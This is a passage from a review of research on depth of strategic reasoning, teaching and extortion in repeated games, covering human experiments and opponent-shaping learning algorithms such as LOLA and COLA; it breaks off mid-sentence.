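The first two steps of reasoning added almost nothing to a player's expected payoff, the third added 2.6 shekels, and the fifth would have reduced it by 6.2. In equilibrium, players choose at random among these six requests, with probabilities that give each request an expected payoff of 20 shekels. A player who used those probabilities against the participants in this experiment would have averaged about 20.3.

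In both this game and the two-thirds game, reasoning too many steps hurts a player who is certain that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to all the lower levels in their true relative proportions. In the two-thirds game with an average of 1.5 steps (τ = 1.5), players who take one, two, three and four steps guess about 33, 27, 24 and 23, and the target is about 22. Each extra step brings the guess closer to the target, but by less than the step before.

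Some people seem to hold mixed beliefs of this kind. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked one set of participants to predict how another set had played. The predictions often included a few naive players alongside others who best respond to them. Costa-Gomes and Crawford looked for players who best responded to how the others actually played, and their strictest classification found one in 88, which suggests that few people get the proportions right.

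Camerer and colleagues also estimated how much more people would have earned by best responding to the model's predictions. The gain was between 7% and 9% in four sets of games and 40% in the fifth, where the equilibrium requires random play. Following the equilibrium prediction helped less, and in the fifth set it lowered earnings by about 5%.

Camerer and colleagues discuss a betting game with four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. The bet happens only if both players agree to it. The first player then wins 32 in A, loses 28 in B, wins 20 in C and loses 16 in D, and the second player's payoffs are the reverse. The first player learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. The second player can identify A and D but can't tell B from C.

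If the state is A, the second player knows it and won't bet, so a first player who hears "A or B" can't win the 32 but can lose 28. In the first round of an experiment by Sovik (2000), 77% of players in this position bet anyway and lost an average of about 11.6 per bet, which one more step of reasoning would have prevented.

The same reasoning, carried further, implies that nobody should accept a bet the other side wants. If the first player never bets on hearing "A or B", a second player who hears "B or C" can win nothing in B and could lose 20 in C, so should also decline. But the first players did bet, often enough that a second player who heard "B or C" gained about 5.5 on average by betting. Someone who reasoned all the way to equilibrium would have missed that gain. The extra step protects a player from a better-informed opponent only when that opponent really does reason that way.

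### Depth as a response to the opponent

People may be able to reason through more steps than they usually do. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained 148 other participants to work out a particular type's guesses, then had them play against a computer whose rule they knew. Most could identify even the equilibrium guesses. This was a somewhat selected group, because people who failed a test of understanding had been dismissed. Still, the result suggests that many people stop at one or two steps because of what they expect from others.

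In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) varied what players of the two-thirds game believed about their opponents' sophistication. The players' guesses depended strongly on those beliefs, so a person who plays at level 1 may be capable of much deeper reasoning but expect naive opponents.

Expectations can't explain every shallow guess, though. When only two people play the two-thirds game, the lower guess always wins, so a player who guesses 0 can't lose and doesn't need to think about the other player. In experiments by Camerer and colleagues, the average guess was still 54 among 24 students at a community college and 22 among 24 students at Caltech. Many of them evidently hadn't understood how the game works.

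Incentives also seem to matter. Camerer and colleagues report that estimated depth roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person per round, though only 14 people played for the higher stakes. They also found that asking players what they expected others to do sometimes led them to reason further. Schipper and Zhou mention a theory by Alaoui and Penta (2016) that fits this pattern, in which people take another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the mental effort. But making the game easier doesn't necessarily lead to more steps. Arad and Rubinstein tried two variants of their game, one of which made 20 an even more attractive starting point, and neither increased depth of reasoning.

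If a player's depth of reasoning depends on beliefs about the opponent, a rival who can influence those beliefs can influence play. In the 11–20 game, for example, a rival who convinces a player that it will request 20 can expect the player to request 19, so the rival requests 18 and collects 38. If the rival instead convinces the player that it reasons at level 3 and will request 17, a player who wants to stay one step ahead requests 16, and the rival requests 15 and collects 35. The player could have had 20 for certain by requesting 20, so the first deception costs the player 1 shekel and the second costs 4.

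A player who always requested 20 without reasoning about the rival would be sure to receive 20, but this would help the rival even more. A rival who knows the player does this can request 19 and collect 39.

In games with several moves, a rival's play can influence what others believe about how deeply it reasons. In Schipper and Zhou's version of level-k reasoning, players use each move to rule out levels that wouldn't have made it, then assume the opponent has the highest level that remains. Since they only consider levels below their own, a deep rival can pass for a shallower player, like the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game.

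### Levels that don't carry over

A rival who measures someone's depth of reasoning in one setting may also not be able to rely on that measurement in another. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between the families. Even knowing which of two people reasoned more deeply in one family didn't help predict which would in the other. People's levels were fairly consistent from game to game within one family, but not within the other. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict people's levels either.

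Group averages seem steadier. Camerer and colleagues used the τ from four sets of games to predict play in a fifth, and the predictions were only a little worse than when they fitted τ to the fifth set. But τ differed a lot between the groups that played the guessing game. Company chief executives had an estimated τ of 1.0, about the same as a group of 80-year-olds, while portfolio managers had 2.8 and game theorists 3.7.

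The cognitive hierarchy model did less well in a much broader recent test. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, generated 883,320 variations on the 11–20 game, including cooperative and zero-sum versions, and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. Of the prediction methods they compared, the best used language-model agents told to reason to different depths, in proportions chosen to match Arad and Rubinstein's data. In the average game, these agents gave the choices people made 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did.

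The cognitive hierarchy model therefore seems to have predicted no better than equilibrium in these games, although it had clearly beaten equilibrium in Camerer and colleagues' data. This doesn't refute the idea that people reason in steps, since the agents that did best were told to reason this way. The problem is more likely the model's fixed assumptions about what level 0 does and how many people are at each level, which may suit some games much better than others.

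### When people see the results

Most of these experiments deliberately left out feedback. Costa-Gomes and Crawford explain that even unsophisticated learners can reach equilibrium after enough rounds, so feedback would make it hard to tell reasoning from learning. But without feedback, the experiments can't show how people learn. Two people at level 2 might differ in how quickly they change their minds and in whether they suspect that an opponent wants them to.

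Nagel's experiment is an exception, because each group played four rounds and saw everyone's guesses after each round. In one of the two-thirds groups, the average guess fell from 37.7 to 20.2, then to 10.0 and 3.2. This fall would mean that people were reasoning more and more deeply only if they were still starting from 50, but Nagel argues that they started from the previous round's average.

Suppose that average was 30. A player who expects the others to repeat their guesses will guess 20. A player who expects everyone else to make that same adjustment will reason one step further and guess about 13, which Nagel calls "anticipatory learning". In the two-thirds groups, guesses in this region made up 31% of the total in the second round and 48% in the fourth, more than at any other step. They were also usually the best guesses to make.

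Nagel concludes that people didn't reason more deeply with experience. That is fair for the typical player, but in these groups the share of guesses three or more steps below the previous average rose from about 19% in the second round to 33% in the fourth.

Players may also adjust their guesses without modeling other people. A player who guessed too high may cut further below the last average next time, and one who guessed too low may cut less. Excluding the winners, 73% of the changes went in the direction this rule predicts, while only 58% fit the simpler rule that players always cut further than before. A person following the first rule is close to a naive learner, and a rival who controlled the results they saw could predict their next move fairly well. A person who anticipates others' adjustments would be harder to predict this way, but the two kinds of player often make the same guess.

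Depth, or at least the ability that goes with it, does seem to help when people play repeatedly. In a study by Gill and Prowse (2016), which Schipper and Zhou list among studies of learning between games, people repeated a guessing game. Players who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more, even as play in general approached equilibrium. They also reasoned more deeply when they faced abler opponents, while players with lower scores didn't adjust. Of the results in this section, this one is the most encouraging for the view that depth makes a learner robust, but the people it compares differ in more than depth. Their opponents were also trying to win the contest, not to teach them a false pattern as players do in experiments on strategic teaching.

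A few of Nagel's participants tried to steer the others. When the target was four thirds of the average, the best guess from the second round onward was 100, and by the fourth round 68% of the players chose it. Some of the rest said they wanted to bring the average back down. They had little chance of succeeding, because one person in a group of 17 who guesses 0 instead of 100 lowers the average by only about 6.

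## Experiments in which people are taught, steered or extorted

One partner is much easier to steer than a group of 17. Strategic teaching, as economists call it, is a form of shaping in which a player accepts a lower payoff for a while to change the later behavior of a partner who learns from experience. A teacher has to anticipate how the partner's play will change, so teaching belongs on the ladder of learning.

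### Teaching a partner

*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) introduced the model from the first section, in which adaptive players learn from experience and sophisticated players forecast that learning. Sophisticated players who are farsighted plan several rounds ahead, so they may choose to teach. The researchers fitted the model to guessing games and to repeated trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who might abuse that trust. The trusted player can teach by behaving honestly early on and using the resulting reputation later. The model predicted people's choices better than a version with only adaptive learners.

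That evidence of teaching is indirect because it depends on how well a model fits. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) reports a related test with about 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions, in which the teaching model fitted only modestly better than its rival. In the teaching model, "short-run" players always learn adaptively and only "long-run" players can foresee how others learn, so its fit can't show whether a short-run player with foresight would have been harder to teach.

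In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) found a more direct way to detect teaching. They had 64 students play two games with three actions per player. Each game had one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and no other outcome would have been better for both players. Each pair played one game for 20 rounds, then everyone changed partners and played the other game. In every round, the students also estimated the probability of each of their partner's actions, and earned more if they were accurate.

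The researchers looked for rounds in which a student played the equilibrium action even though another action would have paid more given the student's own stated beliefs. When students departed from their best response in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in one game and 46% in the other. If they had departed at random, they would have chosen it about a third of the time. The rates fell in the second half, as one would expect if teaching is an investment.

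About half the pairs settled on the equilibrium, 17 of 32 in one game and 16 of 32 in the other. In the first of these games, the partner whose actions settled first had settled on the equilibrium action by round 3.4 on average, but didn't hold beliefs that justified it until round 7.3. The other partner's actions and beliefs settled at almost the same time, around round 8. Sorting the partners by when their actions settled could account for part of this contrast, though the contrast became stronger when the researchers excluded students who had played the equilibrium action from the start.

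Teaching often failed because the partner's beliefs changed too slowly. In one pair, the teacher played the equilibrium action for ten rounds in a row, but the partner never expected it strongly enough for the matching action to be a best response. The partner played the matching action three times, then dropped it, although sticking with it from round 4 would have raised the partner's earnings by 37%. Across the pairs that never reached equilibrium, attempts at teaching lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In successful pairs where one partner led, the other followed after about 3.2 rounds. Students in the unsuccessful pairs were at least as good at best responding to their own beliefs as students in the successful pairs, so the problem was their beliefs about what their partners would do.

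These students were hard to teach because they learned slowly, and in this case that cost them money. A follower who realized they were being taught would probably have gone along with it sooner. In the data, such a person would look the same as a fast learner, because both would have followed within a few rounds.

Hyndman and colleagues also made teaching harder by giving players new partners every round, hiding the partner's payoffs or adding a fourth action. Fewer pairs reached equilibrium, although the drop with a fourth action was small enough to be due to chance. Standard models of adaptive learning predict that none of these changes should matter.

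Resisting a teacher makes more sense when the partners want different things. *Dumbing down rational players* (Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) used a game with three equilibria that the two players ranked differently, including a compromise that gave both a middling payoff. Partners again stayed together. The researchers counted an action as teaching if it gave a low payoff at the time but was likely to move the partner toward a better outcome later. Players pushed hard for their own favorite equilibrium despite the compromise. The more tenacious ones tended to get it, which left their partners worse off, so adapting less was an advantage, as it is in extortion.

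People also teach more when it pays more. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games*, studied four games, each lasting 20 rounds, with two actions, X and Y. Both players did better if they both played X than if they both played Y, but playing X alone was costly. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and how often row players chose X when their stated beliefs made Y the better choice:

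| Both play X | Both play Y | Row player alone plays X | Share of choices that look like teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 38% |
| 40 | 12 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 23% |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 17% |

The column player's payoffs were the same in all four games, and column players taught in 18% to 24% of their choices.

This experiment also comes close to measuring whether people expect others to learn. After playing an action themselves, players thought their partner was more likely to play it too, by 14 to 21 percentage points beyond what the partner's past moves alone would suggest. Some players may just have assumed that their partner thought as they did, but the pattern also fits people who know that their partner learns from their moves. They don't seem to have looked far ahead, though. In the best-fitting model of the row players, the next round's payoff had at most about a quarter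 of the weight of the current one.

### People against programs

When both players are people, it is hard to know what either is responding to. Researchers can avoid this by replacing one player with a program.

In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) had 30 volunteers play a treasure hunt. In each round, a program hid a treasure on the left or the right, and the person won a coin for digging on the same side and lost one otherwise. Everyone played 150 rounds against a program built on level-k reasoning and 150 against one that chose at random. The random program roughly broke even, while the level-k program beat 27 of the 30 people. An older machine, designed by D. W. Hagelbarger, had won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (about 53%) by looking for patterns without any theory of reasoning levels.

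In the level-k program's model of people, a level-0 person expects the program to repeat its last move and digs there. A level-1 person expects the program to avoid the side where the person dug last, so digs on the other side. Working through the levels gives this pattern, where "repeat" and "switch" refer to the person's own previous choice:

| Level | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
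| 0 | Repeat | Switch |
| 1 | Switch | Switch |
| 2 | Switch | Repeat |
| 3 | Repeat | Repeat |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the levels repeat. After each round, the program updates its estimates of the person's level and of how wins and losses change that level. It then picks the side the person is less likely to choose, with a little randomness to hide its method.

The program beats people because they are regular about when they repeat a choice and when they switch. It can predict them without working out how deeply they reason. After a win, for example, levels 0 and 3 lead to the same choice. Someone who reasons a level deeper without becoming less regular is just as easy to predict. A person could break even by choosing at random, or do better by learning to predict the program, which also learns. But the program only tries to win the current round, so it exploits how people adapt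 without trying to change what they learn. Its 27 wins are therefore stronger evidence that people are predictable than that they can be shaped.

In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers defend a simulated computer network for 40 rounds. Each round, the defender protected one of six nodes and a reinforcement-learning program attacked one. Half the people saw only the payoffs and the results. The other half also saw forecasts derived from a model of the attacker's choices. The researchers classify this as the information a level-1 defender would use against a level-0 attacker.

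The forecasts made little difference. People who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the others, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped acting at random, the gap was 1.5 percentage points, also well within chance. The test wasn't sensitive, because the attacker could take at most one node per round and the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. People also chose which version to join instead of being randomly assigned.

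Both groups tended to defend the same node again after a success. Choosing among the six nodes at random would repeat the previous choice 17% of the time. After a successful defense, people repeated their choice 36% of the time if they had the forecasts and 27% if they didn't. After a failure, the figures were 13% and 8%. Automated defenders showed no similar tendency. An attacker that knew about this could target the node a person had just defended unsuccessfully, since the person would probably have moved on. The attacker in the experiment learned only from its own results and had no explicit model of the defender.

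### Refusing an extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortion on 60 biology students. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person. Two programs were extortioners. The stronger one gained three times as much over the mutual-defection payoff as its opponent did, the same ratio as in the example from the theory of extortion. The other two programs were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the other player.

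| Program | Program's average payoff per round | People's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | 34.2% for the two extortioners together |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 | |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | 67.7% for the two generous programs together |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | |

The extortioners earned more than every person they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. If people had cooperated in every round, the extortioners would have earned the most. Excluding the €10 show-up fee, people averaged about €0.13 a round against the strong extortioner and €0.28 against the strongly generous program.

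People's cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while their cooperation with the extortioners went from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance. By the end, a third of the people facing an extortioner had stopped cooperating altogether, and fewer than 14% cooperated every time.

Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost the person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents, close to the one-to-three ratio that the theory predicts. But the program couldn't change its rule, so people who refused to cooperate gained nothing in return.

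Hilbe and colleagues attribute much of the refusal to a concern for fairness. The generous programs were just as hard to figure out as the extortioners and gave people a similar financial incentive to cooperate, so slow learning alone shouldn't have produced such a large difference. More than half the participants also said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

But simple reciprocity could account for most of the difference. Over the whole experiment, people cooperated 81% of the time after the program cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. If everyone had followed exactly this rule in a long game, they would have cooperated in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, which is close to the observed rates. The extortioners never opened with cooperation and never cooperated after the person defected, so a player who mostly copies the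 other side rarely establishes cooperation with them.

A person can follow this rule without noticing the extortion or working out the reasoning behind it. The habit may come from a sense of fairness, as Hilbe and colleagues suggest, but it would work the same way without one. The rule also resembles the forgiving version of tit-for-tat, against which an adaptive extortioner does better by demanding less. People might therefore have some protection when they enter these games, even if they don't reason about extortion, although individuals varied widely, which the average rule hides.

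### When the extortioner is a person

Refusing to go along with a human extortioner could benefit a player, because the extortioner might give in. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs played for the ordinary payoffs. In others, one named player would receive an extra €10 for earning at least 10% more than the partner. In a third group, either player could win this bonus.

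| | No bonus | Bonus for a named player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Average payoff per round, before any bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |

Without a bonus, none of the players seemed to extort, and nine seemed to play a generous strategy. With a bonus for a named player, 10 of the 18 named players won it. Their partners often defected in response, which lowered both players' payoffs, but the players who seemed to be extorting didn't become more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, these players were less likely to return their partner's cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

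The €10 bonus changes the standoff described in the theory of extortion, where the extortioner has less to gain than the victim from holding out. The bonus was slightly more than the average player earned in all 49 rounds, so getting ahead was worth many rounds of mutual defection. The apparent extortioners earned less than the generous players in pairs without an extortioner before the bonus was counted, but more once it was included. A partner could still have blocked the bonus by defecting in every round, but would have given up all the gains from cooperation.

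Becks and Milinski identified the extortioners afterwards, partly because they had come out ahead. This makes it hard to know how often refusal works. Eight of the named players missed the bonus, and some of them may have tried to extort a partner who wouldn't allow it. Any who did would not be counted among the extortioners who refused to soften.

Players' ratings of one another weakly suggest that people resented extortion less when they had an equal chance at the bonus. On a scale from 1 (would very much like to play with the same partner again) to 7 (not at all), extortioners scored 5.1 when only they could win the bonus and 3.5 when both players could. The overall cooperation rate was 35% in both cases, so the extra resentment didn't visibly lead to more defection. The ratings cover only eight and eleven extortioners, however, while the cooperation rate includes everyone.

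### Fairness, slow learning or foresight

A person who withholds cooperation from an extortioner may not have realized that cooperating would raise their own payoff, may object to the unfair split, or may hope to change the extortioner's behavior. All three reasons can produce the same moves, but only the last requires a theory of mind in Press and Dyson's sense.

Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, tried to connect people's reasoning to their ability to escape extortion. He reanalyzed an experiment in which 50 people repeatedly chose which of two ultimatum offers to make to a program. They made 120 choices with each of two programs. The first program's decisions depended mostly on its own share, while the second's also depended on how equal the split was. In the model that best fitted people's choices, they estimated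 how likely each offer was to be accepted, which Pulcu counts as at least second-order theory of mind. He expected such people to escape extortion, but the first program still ended up with more than they did.

This is weak evidence against deeper reasoning. The programs accepted or rejected offers according to fixed probabilities, so insight could not have changed their behavior, and neither used an extortion strategy. Estimating the chance of acceptance also belongs on the ladder of choices, not the ladder of learning. Pulcu inferred the depth of reasoning from a single type of model that fitted the group, so the result doesn't show whether the deeper reasoners among the 50 did better or worse.

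Experimenters could separate the three motives by changing what people know, or who benefits:

| Why the person refuses | Tell the person what each reply currently earns | Tell the person that the opponent can never change | Give the opponent's winnings to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't worked out that cooperation pays | Refusal should stop | Refusal should continue | Refusal should continue |
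| Objects to an unfair split | Refusal should continue | Refusal should continue | Refusal should fade |
| Hopes to change the opponent | Refusal should continue | Refusal should stop | Refusal should continue |

Existing results don't separate the motives this cleanly. For instance, the success of extortion in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* is compatible with all three explanations. The long games gave people more time to learn, and knowing that they faced a computer could have weakened both their objection to unfairness and their hope of changing the computer's behavior.

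Asking participants what they expected, as the teaching experiments did, would also help. If people said they expected cooperation to raise their earnings but still refused to cooperate, slow learning could not be the reason. Experimenters could then ask whether they thought refusing would change how the opponent played later.

None of these experiments compared how deeply each person reasoned with how easily that person could be taught or extorted. The one-shot tests from the previous section would be a poor basis for that comparison, because they measure levels of reasoning about choices, and a person's level often doesn't carry over from one kind of game to another. A better measure would be how much a person expects their own moves to change a partner's later moves. The belief questions in the coordination games already come close to measuring this.

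Such a study would also need both a fixed extortioner and one that adapts. People with more foresight should give in sooner to an opponent they know will never change, and hold out longer against one that might. An experiment with only a fixed extortioner could therefore make people with more foresight look easier to extort in general.

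## Simulations with gradient-based shapers: LOLA, higher orders and consistency

Researchers can set how far ahead a program looks by choosing the model of its opponent's learning that it uses, which they couldn't do in the experiments on people. The simplest such program is LOLA, described in the first section, which anticipates one learning step of a naive opponent. Several later shapers began as attempts to fix it.

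### The term that does the shaping

LOLA tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is naive, so it predicts the step

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the look-ahead rate and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the opponent's parameters. If the step is small, the payoff after it is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

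To see which way to move, the shaper differentiates this expression with respect to its own parameters. Part of the result is ∇₁V₁, the naive learner's gradient. Another part appears because the shaper's policy affects how much a given step by the opponent is worth to it. Foerster and colleagues dropped that part and kept the one that comes from the shaper's influence on the step itself, which gives the update

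θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term produces the shaping. In it, ∇₂V₁ is what the shaper would gain from each change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the shaper's policy affects which changes would benefit the opponent.

The extortion example from the first section illustrates the shaping term. The shaper defects after a defection and cooperates with probability q after cooperation, while the learner cooperates in a share c of the rounds. Over a long game, the shaper averages −2 + c(2 − q) and the learner −2 + c(2q − 1). Suppose c is 0.1 and q is 0.4, so the learner rarely cooperates and would lose by cooperating more. A naive learner in the shaper's place would lower q, because its payoff falls by 0.1 per unit of q. But the shaper's payoff rises by 1.6 per unit of c, and the learner's incentive to cooperate rises by 2 per unit of q. With η = 0.1, the shaping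 term is 0.1 × 1.6 × 2 = 0.32, which outweighs the 0.1, so LOLA raises q. Once q passes one half, the learner starts to cooperate more.

As the learner cooperates more, rewarding it reduces the shaper's payoff more. With c close to 1, LOLA keeps raising q to tit-for-tat only if η is at least about 0.5. With η = 0.4, q stops near 0.75, which is extortion. With η below about 1/3, q falls back below 1/2 and LOLA loses the learner's cooperation. So how fairly LOLA treats a learner can depend on the learning rate it assumes for the learner.

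### A first test for an arms race

If LOLA beats a naive learner by anticipating it, an agent that anticipates LOLA might beat LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent. These are the average payoffs per round, with the row player's first:

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
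|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A player does better as a LOLA agent than as a naive learner against every opponent in the table. The second-order agent, which goes one step further, averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 another LOLA agent would have averaged. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that there is no arms race toward ever higher orders, and that two LOLA agents may be a stable pairing among gradient-based learning rules.

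The second-order agent modeled LOLA correctly but still did worse than an agent that wrongly treated LOLA as a naive learner. So an accurate model of how the opponent learns isn't always an advantage, at least for agents that plan a single learning step ahead.

The table is the best evidence so far that deeper opponent modeling protects a learner from being shaped. Against a LOLA shaper, a naive learner averaged −1.54, 0.26 below the shaper, while a LOLA learner averaged −1.04 and matched it. But the LOLA learner may owe this more to the policy it ended up with than to its foresight. Pairs of LOLA agents played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. Tit-for-tat requires no opponent model, so depth may help mainly by leading learners to that policy.

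The results were similar in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Pairs of LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of playing each side half the time in 99% of cases, while naive learners never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a predictable opponent would leave the agent exploitable after the opponent's next learning step. If so, it avoids the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem by looking one step ahead.

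LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against four older learning algorithms, none of which is designed to shape its opponent.

The claim about arms races rests on one game, one step size, and agents that could calculate their payoffs and gradients exactly. Foerster and colleagues gave no proof and left out the results for two second-order agents playing each other, so readers can't tell from the table whether that pairing is also stable. Every attacker they tested followed gradients, and Lu and colleagues later exploited LOLA with a meta-learned shaper.

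### Same behavior, different learning

In the tests above, LOLA could read its opponent's parameters. It does less well when it has to infer them from the opponent's moves. In the Coin Game, two agents, one red and one blue, collect coins on a small grid. An agent gets a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents took coins of their own color about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

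More observation wouldn't necessarily close this gap. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two neural networks that had different weights but played the prisoner's dilemma identically. After a single LOLA update, the two behaved very differently. An agent could therefore know exactly how its opponent currently acts in every situation and still mispredict how it will act after learning, because a gradient step depends on the network's weights as well as on the policy they produce.

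Zhao and colleagues also found that LOLA agents with neural network policies often ended up defecting unconditionally. Their alternative, POLA, measures the size of a learning step by how much it changes behavior, so its ideal form treats policies that behave identically the same way, even if their parameters differ. The practical versions learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA, but they still depend on an assumption about how much an opponent's policy will change.

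### Two riders facing opposite ways

LOLA's assumption about its opponent is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, designed a game to show the harm this can do. Two people sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the tandem works only if their forces roughly cancel. Their losses, which they try to keep low, are

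L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Every point where x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, because neither rider can gain by changing alone. These points are also stable in the technical sense that gradient-based learners with small enough steps should be able to settle there. At each of them, the riders' losses add up to zero.

*COLA*, which the first section mentioned for its description of LOLA as "arrogant", uses this game to study what happens as agents go deeper. It defines each order of LOLA from the one below:

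h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ), h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂).

Here hⁿ is the update an order-n agent makes, and α is both its look-ahead rate and its actual step size. The minus signs appear because the agents reduce losses instead of raising payoffs. Order 0 is the naive learner, order 1 is LOLA, and an agent of order n + 1 assumes its opponent is of order n.

With α = 1, a naive rider's update is 2 − 2(x + y). A LOLA rider therefore expects its partner to ease off by two units for each extra unit it pushes, so pushing looks attractive even where x + y = 1. The partner isn't naive and is making the same calculation. In general, each rider's update at order n is

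2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

Suppose both riders start at x = y = ½, a stable point where both losses are zero, and each takes one step:

| Order | Step by each rider | Loss of each rider afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 4 | 72 |
| 2 | 12 | 600 |
| 3 | 28 | 3,192 |

At a learning rate of 1, each extra level of anticipation makes the riders push harder, and the steps never settle down. But that rate is very high for this game. Even naive riders who start slightly off the line x + y = 1 overshoot it and end up three times as far away on the other side.

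At lower look-ahead rates, the orders of LOLA converge. *COLA* measures inconsistency as the squared difference between the step an agent takes and the correct step given what its opponent actually does. At a rate of 0.3, inconsistency fell from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 for sixth-order LOLA, and at 0.1 it fell from 0.08 to about 0.000002. At 0.5 it hardly changed, and at 1 it grew from 128 to 131,072. Working through the recursion gives a cutoff of 3/8 for convergence in this game. The cutoff varies by game, and in Chicken the higher orders already became less consistent at 0.1.

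Whether deeper modeling leads to a regress depends partly on how large a learning step the agents predict for their opponents. When the predicted steps are small, each further level of modeling changes the update less than the one before.

### Solving for consistency

Calculating many orders is expensive, and above the cutoff it doesn't help. The method that *COLA* introduces, also called COLA, skips the recursion and looks for a pair of update rules, f₁ and f₂, that are right about each other:

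f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂).

Each agent's assumption about the other's update is then correct. If LOLA converges as its order increases, the limit satisfies these equations under mild conditions. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation over many randomly chosen pairs of policies. The trained networks are then used to update the players' policies. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas each extra order of LOLA usually needs a higher derivative.

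In the tandem game, COLA found almost perfectly consistent update rules at every look-ahead rate, including those where the recursion diverges. At a rate of 0.8, a pair of COLA agents converged but a pair of LOLA agents did not. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, COLA pairs reached the equilibrium, while LOLA pairs mostly failed to converge.

Consistency helps the weaker player most clearly in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers either an even split of $10 or a split of $8 to $2 in its own favor, and the responder can refuse the uneven one. The proposer does better to offer the even split if the responder accepts the uneven one less than 5/8 of the time. A naive responder never refuses that often, because each refusal costs it $2. At low look-ahead rates, every method in the comparison ended at the uneven split. At a high rate, only COLA reliably reached the even split.

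Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also depended on the rate. At 0.03, all the methods defected, as the calculation with q would suggest for such a small rate. At 1, COLA pairs came close to the best total payoff with a noisy version of tit-for-tat. COLA's update rules weren't very consistent, though. At the lower rate, their mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, even though COLA was designed to correct LOLA's inconsistency. At the higher rate, it was about 1, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA.

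### Consistent and still arrogant

Researchers had suspected that LOLA leaves stable points because its assumption about the opponent is wrong. *COLA* disproves this. For α = 1, one consistent pair of rules for the tandem is

f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1),

which moves both riders by −4 when x + y = 1. And whatever the look-ahead rate, no consistent pair of linear rules preserves more than one of the infinitely many stable points.

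The equations also have more than one solution. Another consistent pair for α = 1 is

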